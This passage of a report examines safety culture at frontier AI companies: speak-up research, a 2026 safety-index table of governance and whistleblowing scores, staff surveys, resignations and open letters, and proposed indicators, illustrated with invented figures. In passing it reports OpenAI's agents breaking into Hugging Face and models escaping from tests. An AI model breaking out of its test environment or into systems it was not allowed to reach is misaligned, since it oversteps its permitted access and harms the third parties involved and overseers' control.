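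Westrum developed the types from cases, and later researchers turned them into survey questions. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim drew on more than 23,000 survey responses from people in software organizations for a 2018 book. They found that teams with a more generative culture also reported better software delivery. Software organizations are more like AI companies than hospitals are. But the same people rated both their culture and their results, and fast, reliable software delivery does not show whether anyone will stop a dangerous project.

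### Leaders' traits and their circumstances

Frazier and colleagues measured the traits of employees, not of leaders. Their figure for relations with the leader does not separate the leader's character from other influences on the relationship, such as the leader's power over subordinates' pay.

Fred Walumbwa and John Schaubroeck tested leaders' traits more directly in a 2009 study of 894 employees and 222 supervisors at an American financial institution. Employees rated agreeable and conscientious supervisors as more ethical, and employees with more ethical supervisors spoke up more, partly because they felt safer. So a leader's personality seems to affect whether staff raise problems, as Dixon would have expected.

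The evidence is less clear on whether personality matters more than circumstances. Role clarity correlated more strongly with psychological safety than relations with the leader did, for both individuals and teams, but the confidence intervals overlap. Most of the data also come from surveys in which the same person describes both the boss and the workplace, and a contented employee may rate both highly. None of these studies covers chief executives who can dismiss almost anyone. None measures whether a warning changed a decision either, which matters for the OpenAI case because the two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring had already spoken up.

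### What anyone has measured at AI companies

The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. To grade governance, they considered each company's structure, whistleblowing policy and record of handling complaints. The institute separately scored the quality of each whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10.

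| Company | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.5 |
| xAI | F | 1.0 |
| Mistral | F | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | F | 0.0 |

The institute advised OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. The institute's evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and the October dismissals, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect either. The institute also gave no points where it had no information, so a low policy score can mean that a company disclosed little.

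All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work. The institute suggests a benchmark of at least 70% of staff agreeing, in an anonymous survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its notes on each company's reporting culture mainly describe lawsuits, dismissals and leaks, which show how some disputes ended but not how most employees feel.

Scores for written policies also depend heavily on the scoring method. The academic study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75% for a "strong speak-up culture" because the company's framework promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI 1 out of 10. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer, but the institute scored Anthropic's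 and Google's slightly higher. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, had given OpenAI feedback on the earlier version. All the assessors worked from documents, so they could not tell whether anyone at xAI would dare to use its reporting channel.

Staff surveys could show whether employees withhold concerns, but the available figures are poor. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. The question covered concerns about a product's accuracy and abilities as well as its safety, and the 82% includes anyone who had kept quiet even once in their career. AI workers are also a far larger group than the staff of frontier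 developers.

A better survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, is under way for staff of six developers, including Google DeepMind and xAI. It covers what stops people from raising concerns and how companies evaluate those concerns. Respondents choose to take part and need not name their employer, and AIWI will not compare companies. The results should show which obstacles are common, but not at which companies they are worst.

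### Evidence from leaks and former staff

Because so little has been measured, most of the evidence about what happens inside AI companies comes from anonymous employees, former employees, and court cases. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, more than most such articles. That many sources can establish that the fear is widespread enough to take seriously, but not what share of several thousand employees feel it, because satisfied staff have less reason to call a reporter.

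OpenAI also accounts for five of the seven AI rows in the first table. It may have more problems than its rivals, and it has the most known cases of models escaping from tests. But outsiders also have documents about OpenAI that they lack for other companies. These came from a public fight over its leadership, a trial that made its executives' messages public, dozens of lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, and the company's own detailed report on its worst incident.

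The table has no row for Google DeepMind, which reflects a lack of evidence more than a clean record. The institute's notes include a Google AI engineer's claim that the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account. Because the table lists only known failures, it cannot rank the companies, and OpenAI's prominence in it does not show that the others have failed less.

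### Staff who can leave

Soldiers usually cannot resign during a war, and an officer who publicly condemns his government's strategy risks his career and possibly a court martial. AI researchers can often find another well-paid job within weeks. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the most sought-after researchers have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that companies let them criticize rivals and discuss the AI race openly online.

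This gives some of them influence. Curi reports that Greg Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticized, and that employees say they helped push OpenAI towards supporting regulation. But this influence belongs mainly to a small elite. A security engineer on call during a test has much less, even though the engineer's judgement was the one that mattered in June 2026.

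Equity makes a few people rich enough to leave whenever they like, but it gives anyone with unvested shares a strong reason to stay quiet until the shares vest. American officers faced a similar incentive under the traditional military pension, which generally paid nothing to those who left before 20 years of service.

AI staff can also dissent together. On 28 July 2026, employees of several developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build ways to slow automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

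No army has tolerated anything quite like this in wartime, but the letter was not a hard test of the companies' tolerance, because the signatories were asking for something their leaders had already begun to accept. The signatories, who included senior executives, wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary, not for any company to stop. OpenAI responded with a sympathetic statement, which thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces. A week earlier, the company had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

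### Does leaving help?

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice), and that the two can work against each other. He thought the Nigerian railways stayed bad despite competition from trucks because the customers who cared most about good service, and were most likely to complain, had switched. But he also thought that managers listen more carefully to someone who could leave.

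A simple calculation shows how being able to leave can give objectors more influence, and how departures can undo that gain. Suppose four people on a team would object to a dangerous test if they noticed the danger, and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing. At least one of them will object about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). If executives act on 20% of objections from people who cannot leave and 50% from people who can, being able to leave raises the chance that the test is stopped from 15% to 38%. But if three of the four leave and their replacements never object, the chance falls back to 15%.

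Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks objectors at frontier AI companies should leave. In an open letter in October, Bengio (2026) conceded that employees of these companies have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that their safety work does not slow the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. If insiders commonly do the same, many of the people counted as objectors are not really objecting, and losing them would do less harm than it seems. Bengio also runs LawZero, a nonprofit that wants to hire such people, so he has an interest in their leaving, though he presumably founded it because he believes the argument.

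Leaving can also encourage those who stay to speak out. Hirschman later revised his theory after studying East Germany in 1989, where the flight of thousands of citizens helped prompt others to protest in the streets. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had a small but similar effect. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that earlier resignations had brought similar warnings, but that this time key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

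Staff who threaten to leave are not always pushing for more caution. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and so helped bring back Altman, whom the directors had been trying to hold to account.

Being able to leave easily probably helps most with warnings about a company's strategy or politics, because someone who leaves can repeat them in public. It helps much less with warnings about a particular test or model, because those depend on an experienced person being present, with access to the logs, when something goes wrong. Bengio's advice could therefore strengthen public pressure on the companies while making their next accident somewhat more likely, though nobody has measured either effect.

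### Indicators a company could publish

Companies could measure most of the common factors with records they already have or could easily keep. The table gives one indicator for each factor and one way that indicator could mislead. It leaves out whether a second route exists, because many failures occurred despite one, and adds fear because of the research on silence.

| Factor | Indicator | Worrying sign | How it could mislead |
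|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Share of requests to stop or delay that decision-makers uphold | It falls as a launch approaches | Staff may ask only when they are sure to win |
| Unclear decision rights | Time from the first warning to a recorded decision by a named person | Long waits, or no name | A quick refusal looks as good as a quick repair |
| Production pressure | Unreviewed alerts per reviewer | A growing backlog | Reviewers can clear a backlog by reading less carefully |
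| Career dependence | Promotions and departures of people who objected, compared with similar colleagues | Objectors do worse over the next two years | The numbers may be very small |
| Shared assumption | Forecasts of a model's abilities, compared with later test results | Most errors are in the same direction | Forecasters can protect themselves with vague estimates |
| Fear | Share of staff who say anonymously that they can raise safety concerns without fear | Below 70% | The most frightened may not answer |

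The number of warnings is a poor indicator by itself, for the reason Edmondson found in hospitals.

Measuring how long a company took to make a decision requires knowing when the first warning came, and a company under criticism has a reason to give a later date. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep logs of what their agents did and give them to investigators on request. Those logs would help establish when a problem became visible, and a record of who saw each alert and what they did about it would show when someone knew of the problem.

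Outside reviewers would have to check the figures, and staff may not be frank with them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that employees may censor themselves if a bad review could delay a release or lower the value of their shares, or because they worry about confidentiality agreements. Anonymous surveys and private interviews would help, as would a clear statement from managers of what staff may tell a reviewer.

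An invented example shows how the indicators could work together. A developer plans a major launch for July and collects these figures from January to June.

| Invented figures | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from staff | 60 | 35 |
| Median time to a decision | 3 days | 9 days |
| Requests to stop or delay | 12 | 10 |
| Requests upheld | 6 | 1 |
| Staff who can raise concerns without fear | 78% | 61% |

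The other figures suggest that the fall in warnings was not good news. Decisions took three times as long, more staff were afraid, and the share of requests upheld fell from 50% to 10%. There were so few requests that the fall in the share upheld could still be due to chance. If requests had been equally likely to succeed in both periods, a result at least this unfavourable to the second period would occur about 6% of the time.

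The later requests might also have been weaker, so the company asks outside reviewers to read all 22 without knowing the outcomes. The reviewers judge that half the requests in each period deserved a pause. Since the later requests were no weaker, the decision-makers had become harder to convince.

It is still unclear whether the cause was the launch or Dana, the invented executive who decided all 22 requests. If Dana goes back to upholding half the requests after the launch, the deadline probably mattered. If a successor upholds half of them before an equally urgent launch, Dana's judgement or temperament is the more likely explanation. Most of the military cases didn't allow such a clean comparison, but a company that launches several models a year could make one fairly soon.
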